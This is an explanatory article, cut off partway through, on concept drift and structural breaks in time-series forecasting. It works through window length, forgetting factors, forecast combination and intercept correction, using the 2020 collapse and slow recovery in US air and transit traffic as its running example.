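# Concept drift and adaptive retraining in time-series forecasting: when recent data help and when they carry shocks forward

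## Concept drift, structural breaks and what retraining means

Time-series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly airline passengers or hourly electricity demand, by fitting a model to its past values. This works as long as the future resembles the past in the ways the model depends on. Concept drift is the machine learning term for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome. Economists and statisticians more often look at the series itself, and use the term structural break for an abrupt, lasting change in the process that generates it. The usual remedy is retraining, which means fitting the model again with newer data. Forecasters disagree about how much old data to keep, how often to retrain, and whether to retrain at all.

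The spring of 2020 shows why. Suppose a forecaster had to predict US airline passenger numbers in mid-July of that year. Passenger numbers had grown year over year for 29 consecutive months through February. They then fell below the previous year's level by 51% in March, 96% in April and 89% in May, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Traffic Data, May 2020* (2020). April's 3.0 million passengers were the fewest in any month since the bureau's records began in 1974.

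Years of normal data followed by three months of collapse are consistent with two explanations. The collapse may have been a passing shock, after which the series returns to its earlier behaviour. In that case the three months contain almost no information about 2023, and a model that learns from them will forecast too low. Or video calls may have permanently replaced a good part of business travel, in which case the data from before 2020 would be misleading. May's traffic was more than double April's, but that was consistent with both explanations, because traffic could rebound and still stop well short of its old level.

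Airline traffic recovered slowly. The bureau's *November 2023 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Up 8.1% from the Same Month* reported a seasonally adjusted record for that month, and traffic set a higher one in June 2024. The bureau's *May 2026 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Down 0.7% from the Same Month* (2026) reported passenger numbers 4.1% above those of May 2019.

Public transit ridership fell less than air travel but has not fully recovered. Monthly trip counts in *Public Transit Ridership*, a series on the St. Louis Fed's FRED site, were down 41%, 82% and 76% from a year earlier in March, April and May 2020. Trips in July 2026 were still about 16% below July 2019. Remote work is one likely reason. The American Public Transportation Association's *Public Transportation Ridership Update* (2026) puts office occupancy in early 2026 at around 54% of its pre-pandemic level. Trips are still rising slowly,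 so this could be a lasting break or an extremely slow recovery. Either way, a forecaster who predicted a quick return to normal in 2020 would have been wrong for six years, and the depth of the fall did not indicate which series would recover.

### What counts as concept drift

Write *X* for the inputs to a model and *y* for the outcome it has to predict. The joint distribution of the two, which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, splits into two factors:

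p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X)

The first factor, p(X), describes which inputs occur, and the second, p(y | X), describes which outcomes go with given inputs. A forecasting model tries to learn the second. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) counts any change in the joint distribution between two dates as drift. It separates "real" drift, a change in p(y | X), from "virtual" drift, a change in p(X) that leaves p(y | X) unchanged. In the strict sense, concept drift means only real drift.

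A hot summer changes the inputs, but a model of electricity demand can still forecast well if it has already learned how demand responds to heat. If half the households in town buy air conditioners, demand will be higher than before at the same temperature, and the old model will be wrong even on days that look ordinary. In *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles*, Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) list other changes that have this effect in buildings: new staff, a renovation and more solar panels on the roof.

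Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Some authors reserve "concept drift" for slow changes and call an abrupt one "concept shift", while others use "data drift" for a change in the inputs, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, use a narrower definition than most, in which p(y | X) changes while the separate distributions of inputs and outcomes stay the same. Real series seldom change this way; in 2020, for example, nearly everything changed at once.

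Forecasters can't tell what caused a change in the distribution from the change alone. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes and nobody has recorded severity, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, although the treatment works just as well as before. Forecasters often have the same problem, so whether a change counts as concept drift depends partly on what they chose to measure. A model that predicts air travel from fares and the calendar has no input for whether people may leave their homes, so its p(y | X) changed drastically in April 2020. If the model also had a measure of travel restrictions, part of the same collapse would be a change in the inputs, though with no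 earlier pandemic in the data, the model could not have learned how that input affects travel.

Many forecasting models have no inputs except the series' own past, and for these the link between drift and structural breaks is fairly direct. Consider

yₜ = (1 − φ)μ + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is the long-run average, φ is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely each month follows the last, and εₜ is random noise. Suppose φ is 0.5 and μ drops from 100 to 60. The constant term drops from 50 to 30, so any given value last month now goes with a value 20 lower this month. The break in the average is therefore also concept drift, and a model with the old constant will forecast too high every month until someone fits it again. If φ is 1, the constant disappears and the forecast is simply the latest value. That model makes one bad error when the level drops and then carries on from the new level without any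 retraining.

### The shapes of change

Drift can be abrupt, as when an engineer replaces a sensor in a chemical plant with one that has a different calibration. It can be incremental, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Gama and colleagues reserve "gradual" for a transition in which the old and new patterns alternate, as when someone who has started looking for a holiday home keeps going back to adverts for ordinary houses. Drift is recurring when an old pattern returns, as in fashion. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) measures both abrupt and slow drift by width, the end date minus the start date, which is zero for an abrupt change. Heidrich and colleagues treat gradual and incremental drift as one type because the two look so similar in electricity data. They insert artificial drifts into the records of three consumers on a university campus,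 using either a sudden jump of 2 or 4 kilowatts or a ramp that climbs to the same height over 999 hourly steps.

Seasonal change is a borderline case of drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* mentions seasonality as a reason old distributions return, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes predictable change from drift, so hotter weather every summer is part of the concept. The second usage is more convenient for forecasting because a model that takes the month as an input can learn the seasonal pattern once and keep it.

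Statisticians who work with single time series have their own list of the shapes a change can take. In the invented figures below, every series is steady at 100 until a change in month 4.

| Type of change | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transitory change | 100 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Level shift | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
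| Change of slope | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Change of variance | 100 | 115 | 80 | 110 | 95 |

A one-off outlier is not drift, and a model should not adapt to it. A level shift is a structural break in the average. After a change in slope, a forecast based on the old trend gets worse with every step ahead. A change in variance leaves the best single guess at 100, but the forecaster should put a wider range around it.

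In month 4 the first three rows of the table are identical. *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis*, issued by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, on 26 March 2020, addresses this problem. A major economic change first appears as an outlier at the end of the series, and statisticians need further observations before they can reclassify it as a transitory change or a level shift. Eurostat advised treating the first crisis figures as at least a one-off outlier and revising the label later, unless there was already reason to expect an effect on the trend. It warned against treating them as seasonal, because that would mean assuming a similar outbreak every spring. It also expected that the eventual shape might fit none of the standard types, and the airlines' recovery, which took more than three years, does not fit neatly in any row.

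### Origins, horizons and windows

The forecast origin is the date when someone makes a forecast, and the horizon is how many time steps ahead the forecast is for. A forecast made in July for December has a horizon of five months. The gap between the latest data and the month being forecast is often longer. In mid-July 2020, the newest airline figure was for May, seven months before December. The forecaster also can't learn from a December forecast until the December count comes out. The wait between making a forecast and having the outcomes is called the label delay.

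The forecaster also has to choose which past data to fit the model to. An expanding window contains every observation so far. A moving window contains a fixed number of the latest observations, say 36 months, so each new month pushes out the oldest. A forgetting factor instead discounts old data gradually. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of each past observation at every step, so with a factor of 0.9, an observation counts for 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The choice among these methods determines how much three months of collapse affect the fit relative to the years before them.

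In moving-horizon updating, the forecaster fits a model to the current window of data and issues forecasts, then moves the window forward one step and refits the model after each new observation. Gama and colleagues describe the general version as a loop of predicting, diagnosing the error once the true value arrives, and updating, with the option to skip some updates. Heidrich and colleagues compare no retraining, retraining every 30 days, and retraining only when a drift detector raises an alarm. *DeepBooTS* (2025) describes fitting a new ARIMA model whenever the current one's error passes a threshold. ARIMA is a standard family of statistical models that predict a series from its own past values and errors.

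Neural forecasting models have a second window, the lookback window, which is easy to confuse with the first. It is the run of recent values that a trained model takes as input for each forecast. A frozen model, one that nobody updates while it is in use, still receives the latest observations through its lookback window, but the rule that turns those observations into a forecast stays fixed.

"Retraining" can mean refitting a model or respecifying it. Refitting means estimating the same model again on newer data, for instance to get a new value for μ in the equation above. Respecifying means changing the model's structure, perhaps by adding an input or a second lag. Holding means leaving the model unchanged.

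The word "local" also has two unrelated meanings. Forecasters often call a model local when they fit it to one series, such as the sales of one product in one shop, and global when they fit it to many series together. "Single-series model" is a clearer name for this kind of local model. Elsewhere in the literature, a local model is a small model that the forecaster builds from past cases resembling the present one, uses for a single prediction, and then discards. This is a just-in-time model, and its cases may come from one series or from thousands.

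### How forecasters score a method

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a forecasting method from several successive dates, rather than hiding the last part of a series and forecasting it once. With a single test, Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin*, an outlier or level shift near the split can let a poor model beat a better one by luck. In Svetunkov's example, the series has 25 observations. The first forecast starts from observation 15 and covers the next three, then the origin moves forward one observation at a time until it reaches 22. This yields eight forecasts at each of the three horizons, so the forecaster can calculate the error for each horizon separately. For the test to be fair, each forecast must use only information available at its origin.

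A common measure of forecast accuracy is the mean squared forecast error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose six months of data are 100, 98, 102, 70, 92 and 98, and we forecast the next month as the average of the last three months.

| Origin | Observations in the window | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 100, 98, 102 | 100 | 70 | −30 | 900 |
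| Month 4 | 98, 102, 70 | 90 | 92 | 2 | 4 |
| Month 5 | 102, 70, 92 | 88 | 98 | 10 | 100 |

The mean squared forecast error is (900 + 4 + 100) / 3, or about 335. Nearly 90% of it comes from the one month that no method of this kind could have predicted. Squaring the errors lets a few very bad months outweigh all the others, which can distort comparisons of methods over a period that includes 2020.

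The last row also shows carry-over, the part of a past shock that remains in later forecasts because the model was fitted to it. Two months after the shock, the forecast was 88 because the average still included the 70. Without the 70, the average of the other two values would have been 97 and the error only 1. But if the series had stayed at 70, the three-value average would have been too high, and dropping the 70 would have made the error larger.

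### Four views of what to do

Some forecasters favor the newest data because old observations describe conditions that may no longer hold. Others keep the long record but give the shock less weight, arguing that a few extreme months are a poor guide to the years after them. Supporters of just-in-time models prefer to train on past cases that resemble the present, however old those cases are. Some forecasters prefer to update seldom, since every refit takes resources and may only fit the model to noise.

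These views differ on whether anyone can recognise a lasting change in time to act on it, and on whether constant updating still helps when outcomes arrive late. They also differ on how far ahead the forecast reaches, since last month's figure may predict next month very well but the year after next badly.

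## How the length of the data window changes a forecast

Suppose the average of a monthly series jumps to a new level and stays there. A forecaster who knows when this happened must still decide how many earlier observations to keep. Old observations pull the forecast towards the old average, but the forecast is noisy if it uses only a few new ones. Supporters of all four views accept this trade-off, and in the simplest case it takes only a few lines to work out.

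### Bias against noise

Suppose the jump moves the average by dσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise. Assume the noise is independent from month to month and equally large before and after the jump. The forecast for next month is the plain average of v₁ observations from before the jump and v₂ from after it.

Old observations make up a share v₁/(v₁+v₂) of that average, so on average the forecast misses the new level by dσ times this share. Some noise also survives the averaging, with variance σ²/(v₁+v₂), and next month's outcome has noise of its own, with variance σ². The mean squared forecast error is the squared bias plus these two variances. Dividing by σ² gives

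error / variance = 1 + d²(v₁/(v₁+v₂))² + 1/(v₁+v₂)

The 1 is next month's noise, which no method can remove. The second term is the squared bias, which depends on the share of old data and on the square of the jump. The third is the noise in the estimated average, which shrinks with every extra observation, however old.

To find the best mix, write π for the share of old data. Since v₁+v₂ equals v₂/(1−π), the last two terms become d²π² + (1−π)/v₂. The bias grows with the square of π while the noise falls in a straight line, so a small share of old data costs little and helps at once. The sum is smallest at

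π = 1/(2d²v₂)

when this is below 1. When it is 1 or more, the forecaster should use all the old data there is. Here are some cases with four new observations.

| Jump (d) | Old observations | Squared bias | Estimation noise | Error / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
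| 2 | 96 | 3.69 | 0.01 | 4.70 |

With the small jump, the best share is one half, or four old observations, but the choice hardly matters because the best and worst rows differ by only about 5%. With the large jump, even one old observation increases the error, and keeping all 96 nearly quadruples it. Discarding old data can never add more than 1/v₂ to the error, and this limit shrinks as new data come in, whereas the error from keeping old data has no upper limit because it grows with d². This favours short windows, but only if the jump is permanent.

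### When old data are worth keeping

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) extended this reasoning from averages to regression models. According to its Proposition 1, the best window contains a larger share of old data when the break in the coefficients is small, when the noise increases at the break, or when there are few observations since the break.

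The second and least obvious condition is that the old observations are less noisy than the new ones, so each of them reduces the estimation noise by more. With d = 0.5 and eight new observations, the formula in their appendix gives a best share of old data of 25% when the noise is constant and 32% when its variance quadruples at the break. If the best share is already above one half, however, less noisy old data lower it, because fewer old observations are enough. The best share also depends on the number of coefficients. A regression with ten inputs has about ten times as much to estimate as a simple average, so its best share is roughly ten times as large, up to the point where the forecaster should keep all the old data.

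The proposition rests on the strong assumptions that there is a single break, that the errors are uncorrelated over time, and that no further break occurs in the period being forecast. The inputs must also be strictly exogenous, meaning independent of the errors at every date. That rules out the most common forecasting models, which use past values of the series as inputs. For these models, Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, found that the best window also depends on the direction of the break. Estimates of how strongly each month depends on the last are biased in small samples even without a break, and adding old data can reduce that bias, for instance when this dependence has weakened.

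A bigger practical problem is that forecasters don't know d, and usually don't know the date of the break either. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated forecasts that used estimates of both in the formula. In one experiment with 100 observations, the dependence on the previous value fell from 0.9 to 0.7 after observation 75. Using only the data after the true break cut the squared error to 57% of the full-sample figure. Using only the data after an estimated break date cut it to 65%, and the theoretically optimal mix of old and new data cut it to 69%. The mix usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because errors in the estimated size and date of the break outweighed the theoretical gain. Cross-validation, which picks the window that would have best forecast the most recent observations, was more robust. Averaging forecasts from many windows was also more robust in many cases.

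In another experiment, only the noise changed, with its standard deviation rising from 1 to 4 after observation 75. Forecasts based on the full sample were the most accurate, and relying on data after an estimated break raised the squared error by 21%.

### Is the break large enough to matter?

Standard tests check whether a break occurred, but since small breaks are better ignored, a forecaster needs a test for whether the break is large enough to act on. Boot and Pick (2017) constructed one in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*.

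In the example of the jumping average, comparing the error with all the data to the error with only the new data shows that the full sample wins when

d²v₁v₂/(v₁+v₂) < 1

The left side is the squared jump divided by the squared standard error of its estimate. A forecaster should therefore ignore any jump smaller than one standard error. With d = 0.5, 96 old observations and four new ones, the left side is 0.96, so the full sample is very slightly better, as in the table. A month later, with five new observations, it is 1.19, and the forecaster should switch to using only the new observations.

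Boot and Pick's starting hypothesis is that the break is no larger than the size at which dropping the older data starts to improve the forecast. Rejecting it requires much stronger evidence than rejecting the usual hypothesis of no break. If the break date is known, the test statistic must exceed 7.00 at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 in the standard test. An unknown date raises the break size needed, because a forecaster who misdates the break either discards useful data or keeps outdated data. For a break early in the sample, the jump must then be about three standard errors before dropping the older data helps. Later breaks can be smaller.

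A standard test for breaks and a stricter one were applied to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, with forecasts made from July 1970 onwards using windows of 120 months. With a simple model that uses one past value, the standard test found a break in 22% of the windows and the stricter one in 10%. With six past values, the figures were 11% and 4%. Acting only on the breaks that passed the stricter test lowered the average squared error by about 5% with one past value and 7% with six, excluding forecasts where neither test found a break. More than half the breaks that the standard test found were therefore not worth acting on.

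Boot and Pick's method cannot detect very recent breaks, which are the ones a forecaster in a crisis most needs help with. Its search leaves out the first and last 15% of each window, so in a 120-month window the most recent break it can detect is 18 months old. A forecaster in July 2020 had three months of unusual data, too few for the method to detect a break.

A forecaster can also take a weighted average of the two forecasts. If z stands for the left side of the inequality above, the best average gives the full-sample forecast a weight of 1/(1+z) and the forecast from new data the rest. In the example with d = 0.5 and 96 old observations, the weights are almost equal and the error ratio falls to 1.13, lower than for any window in the table. Keeping all the old observations at a reduced weight reduces noise more than keeping four of them at full weight. Again, though, z has to be estimated.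 In Boot and Pick's simulations, the weighted average beat the forecast from new data alone for nearly all break sizes and dates, but the full sample did better still when the break was small and its date uncertain.

### Letting the data choose the window

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, chose the window without relying on a single break date. They assume that the coefficients of the forecasting model change smoothly over time. If a test finds no sign of change, they use the full sample. Otherwise they proceed as follows:

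1. Choose a fairly long pilot window by cross-validation.
2. On that window, fit a regression whose coefficients can change along a straight line, and take their values at the latest date. The straight line removes much of the bias that old data would otherwise cause.
3. For each candidate window, fit an ordinary regression and make a forecast.
4. Choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one from the pilot regression.

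The pilot forecast substitutes for the true current relation, which nobody can observe. Inoue and colleagues proved that this substitution does not affect the choice of window in large samples. They also showed that the best window grows with the two-thirds power of the length of the record, so a record eight times as long needs a window only four times as long. With 200 observations, their narrowest search range covers windows of about 51 to 137 observations.

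Inoue and colleagues tested their method on quarterly US data from 1984 to 2014 against a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth, it often reduced the root mean squared error, by between 1.3% and 7.7%. For inflation, it hardly helped at short horizons, probably because the coefficients of the inflation models were stable. The method did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when one extreme observation dominated the errors. They note that they designed it for smooth change, not outliers.

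More recent methods compare windows directly. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies Huang and Wang's rule, which prefers the longer window, because it is steadier, unless it does significantly worse than a shorter one. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses a related procedure to decide which of two models has been forecasting better. For each window, it measures how far the estimate differs from that of every shorter window and subtracts what noise could explain. The largest remaining difference is the estimated error from stale data. The procedure adds the estimated error from noise and picks the window with the smallest total.

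These methods work well when a difference between recent and older data means the older data are out of date, but after a temporary shock, the recent data are misleading instead.

### Carry-over from a passing shock

Suppose a passing shock moves a series by s for k periods. If the forecast is the average of the last w observations, the k unusual ones contribute a bias of

sk/w

for as long as they are all in the window. The bias then disappears in k steps as they drop out.

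Exponential smoothing is the most common alternative to a fixed window. At each step, the new forecast is a times the latest observation plus 1−a times the previous forecast, which amounts to a forgetting factor of 1−a. One period into the shock, the forecast has moved by as, and the remaining gap is (1−a)s. Each further period shrinks the gap by the same factor, so after k periods the bias is s(1−(1−a)ᵏ). When the shock ends, the bias shrinks by that factor in every period. The bias j periods after the end is therefore

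s(1−(1−a)ᵏ)(1−a)ʲ

If a series normally stands at 100 and falls to 50 for three months, s = −50 and k = 3. When the three months end, a 12-month average is 12.5 too low, and it stays that way for nine more months. A 120-month average is only 1.25 too low, but the error takes ten years to disappear completely. Exponential smoothing with a = 0.3 is 32.9 too low at first but recovers quickly.

Suppose instead that the same three observations are the start of a lasting fall to 50. The forecasts made at that point are the same as before, but they are now too high. After m months at the new level, the 12-month average is too high by 50(1−m/12), the 120-month average by 50(1−m/120), and exponential smoothing by 50 × 0.7ᵐ. The table shows the bias in both cases, ignoring noise. Negative numbers mean the forecast is too low.

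| Months since the third low observation | 12 months, passing | 12 months, lasting | 120 months, passing | 120 months, lasting | a = 0.3, passing | a = 0.3, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.5 | +37.5 | −1.25 | +48.75 | −32.9 | +17.2 |
| 3 | −12.5 | +25 | −1.25 | +47.5 | −11.3 | +5.9 |
| 9 | −12.5 | 0 | −1.25 | +45 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | +43.75 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Sum of squared biases, all months from 0 on | 1,650 | 4,950 | 185 | 93,900 | 2,120 | 580 |

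A shorter window doesn't reduce the total bias from a passing shock. Each unusual observation enters successive forecasts with weights that add up to 1, so over all the forecasts it affects, including those made during the shock, the biases sum to sk, or −150 here, for any of the three methods. The method only determines how the bias is spread over time. Measured by squared error, the 120-month average does best after a passing shock because it spreads the bias most thinly, but it does very badly if the fall is permanent.

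No choice of weights avoids this dilemma. Let W be the total weight that a forecast puts on the three low months: 0.25 for the 12-month average, 0.025 for the 120-month average and 0.66 for exponential smoothing. The forecast is 50W too low if the shock has passed and 50(1−W) too high if the fall is permanent, so the two biases always add up to 50. If the forecaster thinks the fall is permanent with probability q, the expected squared bias is

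2,500 × [(1−q)W² + q(1−W)²]

which is smallest when W = q. In other words, leaving noise aside, the weight on the unusual months should equal the probability that the change will last. A 120-month average suits a forecaster who puts that probability at 2.5%, and smoothing with a = 0.3 suits one who puts it at about two thirds. Few people who choose a window think of it as a bet of this kind, but in the month after a collapse it is one.

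These formulas apply to forecasts of a level. A method that adds its latest error to the next forecast reacts even faster, and a fitted trend can make a shock's effect on the forecast grow with the horizon.

### What recent theory adds

A window gives each observation a weight of either zero or some fixed value. Recent theory covers weights of any shape and models more complicated than an average. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) splits the avoidable error of a weighted fit into a learning error and a drift error, which correspond to the estimation noise and squared bias above. The learning error depends on the effective sample size, defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is 12 for a 12-month average and 5.7 for exponential smoothing with a = 0.3 and a long record, so exponential smoothing recovers quickly from a shock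 but is noisier in ordinary months.

Their results cover observations that depend on each other over time, as they do in most series. For a single break, their error bound for linear models has the same form as the formula for the jumping average: a noise term that falls as the window lengthens, plus a term that grows with the square of the break's size and the square of the share of old data. Their bounds for neural networks are similar, but the noise term falls more slowly as data accumulate. These bounds are upper limits with unspecified constants, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate the best number of months.

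In a second paper, *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler (2026) asked which changes make old data harmful. Much of the earlier theory measures drift by the largest change in expected error across all the models considered. Brock and Nagler instead measure how far the best model has moved, and the two measures can differ greatly. In one simulation, the noise variance rises steadily while the average stays the same. The older measure rises too, which would favor discarding old data, even though the best forecast never changes and all the old data remain useful. This explains why the full sample gave the best forecasts in Pesaran and Timmermann's experiment where only the noise changed.

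The same holds for a change in the inputs, the "virtual" drift of the previous section, provided the model has the right form. If the model fits a straight line to a curve, a shift in the inputs also changes which line fits best.

Even when the best model moves, the older measure overstates how much the drift harms the forecast. Slow drift produces a small bias, and squaring it makes it smaller still. If the best coefficient moves by 0.001 noise standard deviations per period, Brock and Nagler's formula gives a memory of about 100 periods, ignoring constants, while the older approach gives about 32. This is a good argument for longer windows under slow drift, though the analysis doesn't cover abrupt breaks.

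Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, study how to weight past data for decisions such as how much stock to order, when the distribution can move only a limited distance in each period. They find the weights that give the strongest guarantee against a bad outcome. Under steady drift, their simplest solution has weights that fall in a straight line with age until they reach zero. Across a wide range of settings, these triangular weights did better than either a plain window or exponential smoothing.

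At equal noise, triangular weights draw on slightly more recent data than a fixed window or exponential smoothing. A window of 90 observations has an effective sample size of 90, and its observations are on average about 45 periods old. Exponential smoothing with the same effective sample size has an average age of about 45 too. Triangular weights reach that effective sample size by spanning 120 observations, with an average age of 40. They keep some information from observations that a window would drop, without the long tail of very old data in exponential smoothing.

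All of these shapes assume that older observations resemble the future less. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when earlier conditions return, and that good weights then require knowing or estimating the path the distribution takes. A passing shock is the simplest example. By 2023, US air travel looked much more like 2019 than like April 2020, but any weights that decline with age would have given April 2020 more weight than any month of 2019.

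Choosing the weights from the data doesn't solve this. Brock and Nagler point out in *Beyond Discrepancy* that such methods need an additional assumption, for instance that a recent stretch of data resembles the near future. In July 2020 nobody knew whether it would. A rule that compares short windows with long ones would have found a huge difference and chosen a short window, whether or not the collapse was going to last.

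## The case for following the most recent data

A forecaster who chose a short window in July 2020 would have been betting that the change was permanent. Some economists think forecasters should usually favour that bet. David Hendry, Michael Clements, Jennifer Castle and Jurgen Doornik argue that most serious forecast failures come from unexpected shifts in the level of a series. Because nobody can foresee these shifts, they prefer methods that recover quickly afterwards to methods that explain the past well. Liudas Giraitis and George Kapetanios arrive at similar methods because they want forecasts that work even when the kind of change is unknown.

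### Why shifts in level do the most damage

In the first section's example, the average μ dropped from 100 to 60 while φ, the link between one month and the next, stayed at 0.5. A model that still uses the old average forecasts 20 too high one month ahead, 35 three months ahead and almost 40 a year ahead.

Suppose instead that φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the average stays at 100. The model's forecasts now return to 100 too fast, but they are too high about as often as they are too low. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) derives the general result that a change in the link between periods causes no systematic error if the long-run average is constant.

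Forecasts from almost all widely used models return to a built-in average or long-run relation. In an April 2020 column on VoxEU, an economics website, the same three economists argued that simple devices have so often beaten theory-based models in economics because, after a shift, the theory-based models keep returning to an average that no longer exists. They expected epidemiological models to have the same problem, partly because governments react to predictions of mass deaths and so change the course of the epidemic.

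Castle and colleagues also give an example from UK GDP. They fitted two models to monthly data from January 2019 to December 2020, which include the largest fall ever recorded, and then forecast one month ahead until June 2022. The first model predicted each month only from the month before. The second had seven extra terms for the lockdown period, four for shifts in level and three for single unusual months. The second model fitted the past much better but forecast very badly, while the first forecast well.

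The simple model did well partly because it could not represent the lockdown. The unexplained shifts pushed its estimate of φ towards 1, so its forecasts stayed close to the latest value.

A good explanation of the past can still improve forecasts. Castle and colleagues mainly suspect that the detailed model failed because it treated the lockdown only as shifts in level when φ had changed too, though overfitting and bad luck may have contributed. They show that adding terms for a change in φ can improve forecasts considerably. But in January 2021 a forecaster would have had to specify that change correctly, which the simple model didn't require.

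### Giving recent data more weight

Standard software for exponential smoothing picks the forgetting factor that would have forecast best over the whole record, which can be a poor guide after a change. The software that Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, in *Adaptive forecasting*, describe picks it from recent performance instead. At each forecast origin it works as follows:

1. For a candidate factor between 0.001 and 1, calculate what it would have forecast for each of the last 50 periods, using only earlier data each time.
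2. Average the squared errors of those 50 forecasts.
3. Search for the factor with the lowest average, and use it to forecast the next period.
4. Fit a small autoregression to the past forecast errors, and add its prediction of the next error to the forecast.

In a simulated series whose average changed slowly, the first three steps gave a mean squared forecast error of 0.39 over the last 100 forecasts. The fourth step lowered it to 0.29, because the noise tended to reverse from one observation to the next.

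The choice of factor adapts with a delay. Just after a sudden collapse, only one of the 50 test forecasts is very bad, and every factor missed that month by a similar amount, so it barely helps choose between them. The following month helps more, because a low factor does well if the series stayed down and badly if it bounced back.

Forecasters can also avoid choosing a single window. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, fit the same model to many windows of different lengths, all ending at the latest observation, and average the forecasts with equal weights. This favors recent data because the latest observations are in every window. If the model is a simple average and the windows are 12, 24 and 36 months long, the latest 12 months get 61% of the weight, the 12 months before them 28% and the oldest 12 months 11%.

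Pesaran and Pick calculated the gain from averaging forecasts over different estimation windows, using 100 observations with a jump of one noise standard deviation ten observations before the end. The squared error is 1.82 times the noise variance with the full sample and 1.51 times with an average over all windows of 5 to 100 observations. It would be 1.10 times for a forecaster who knew the date of the jump and used only the ten new observations. If there is no jump, averaging raises the error by less than 1%. In simulations where the forecaster had to estimate the date, averaging had a lower error than using only post-break data for jumps of up to 0.75 standard deviations, but a higher error for a jump of one. Window averaging therefore protects against moderate breaks with little loss of accuracy when there is no break, but it adapts too slowly after a collapse like that of April 2020.

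The gains were small on real data. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock index futures, with data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows gave a root mean squared error about 3% lower than using just the data after the last estimated break, but only 0.2% lower than using all the data.

The simplest blend combines two forecasts, one from a recent window and one from the whole record. In *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023) used LightGBM, which builds forecasts from decision trees, to train one global model on the last 200 observations of each series and another on all of them. They then combined the two forecasts with weights that change at every step. Their first rule gives each model a weight equal to the other model's share of the combined squared error at the previous step. If the recent model's last error was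 2 and the full-record model's was 4, the squared errors are 4 and 16, so the recent model gets a weight of 16/20, or 0.8. Their second rule starts from equal weights and adjusts them slightly after each error.

Liu and colleagues tested both rules on 2,000 simulated series with a sudden change. The slower rule had an average root mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the best standard method, an autoregression fitted to all the data. The rule that depends entirely on the last error did worse than the autoregression, at 0.58. However, they created the change by joining two runs of the same random process with different starting values, which is not a lasting shift in level. They also knew of no suitable real data to test on.

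### Adding back the last error

Intercept correction, which Clements and Hendry studied in 1996, adjusts a model's forecast without changing the model. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) describes its most common form, in which the forecaster adds the latest error to every forecast over the coming period. If the model predicted 100 and the outcome was 60, the error is −40, and a new forecast of 100 becomes 60. The name comes from the model's constant term, or intercept, because the forecaster treats the error as evidence that the average has changed. Forecasting the change from the latest value, rather than the level, has a similar effect because it removes the average built into the model.

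Adding all of the latest error to the next forecast is rarely best, since part of it is noise and the rest may not last. To work out how much to add in a simple model, suppose the last period brought a surprise of size s on top of ordinary noise with variance v. The surprise lasts into the next period with probability p and otherwise vanishes. The forecaster adds a share k of the error.

If the surprise lasts, the corrected forecast still misses (1−k)s of it. If it vanishes, the correction itself causes an error of ks. The last error also contained noise, so the correction adds noise with variance k²v, and the next outcome has its own noise v. The expected squared error is

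p(1−k)²s² + (1−p)k²s² + k²v + v

which is smallest when

k = ps²/(s²+v)

Without noise, the best share is p, which matches the previous section's rule that the weight on unusual months should equal the probability that the change will last. Noise lowers the best share, to 0.9p for a surprise of three noise standard deviations (s² = 9v). The table shows the expected squared error for a surprise of this size, as a multiple of v.

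| Probability that the surprise lasts | Best share | Error with no correction | Error with half the last error | Error with all of it | Error with the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

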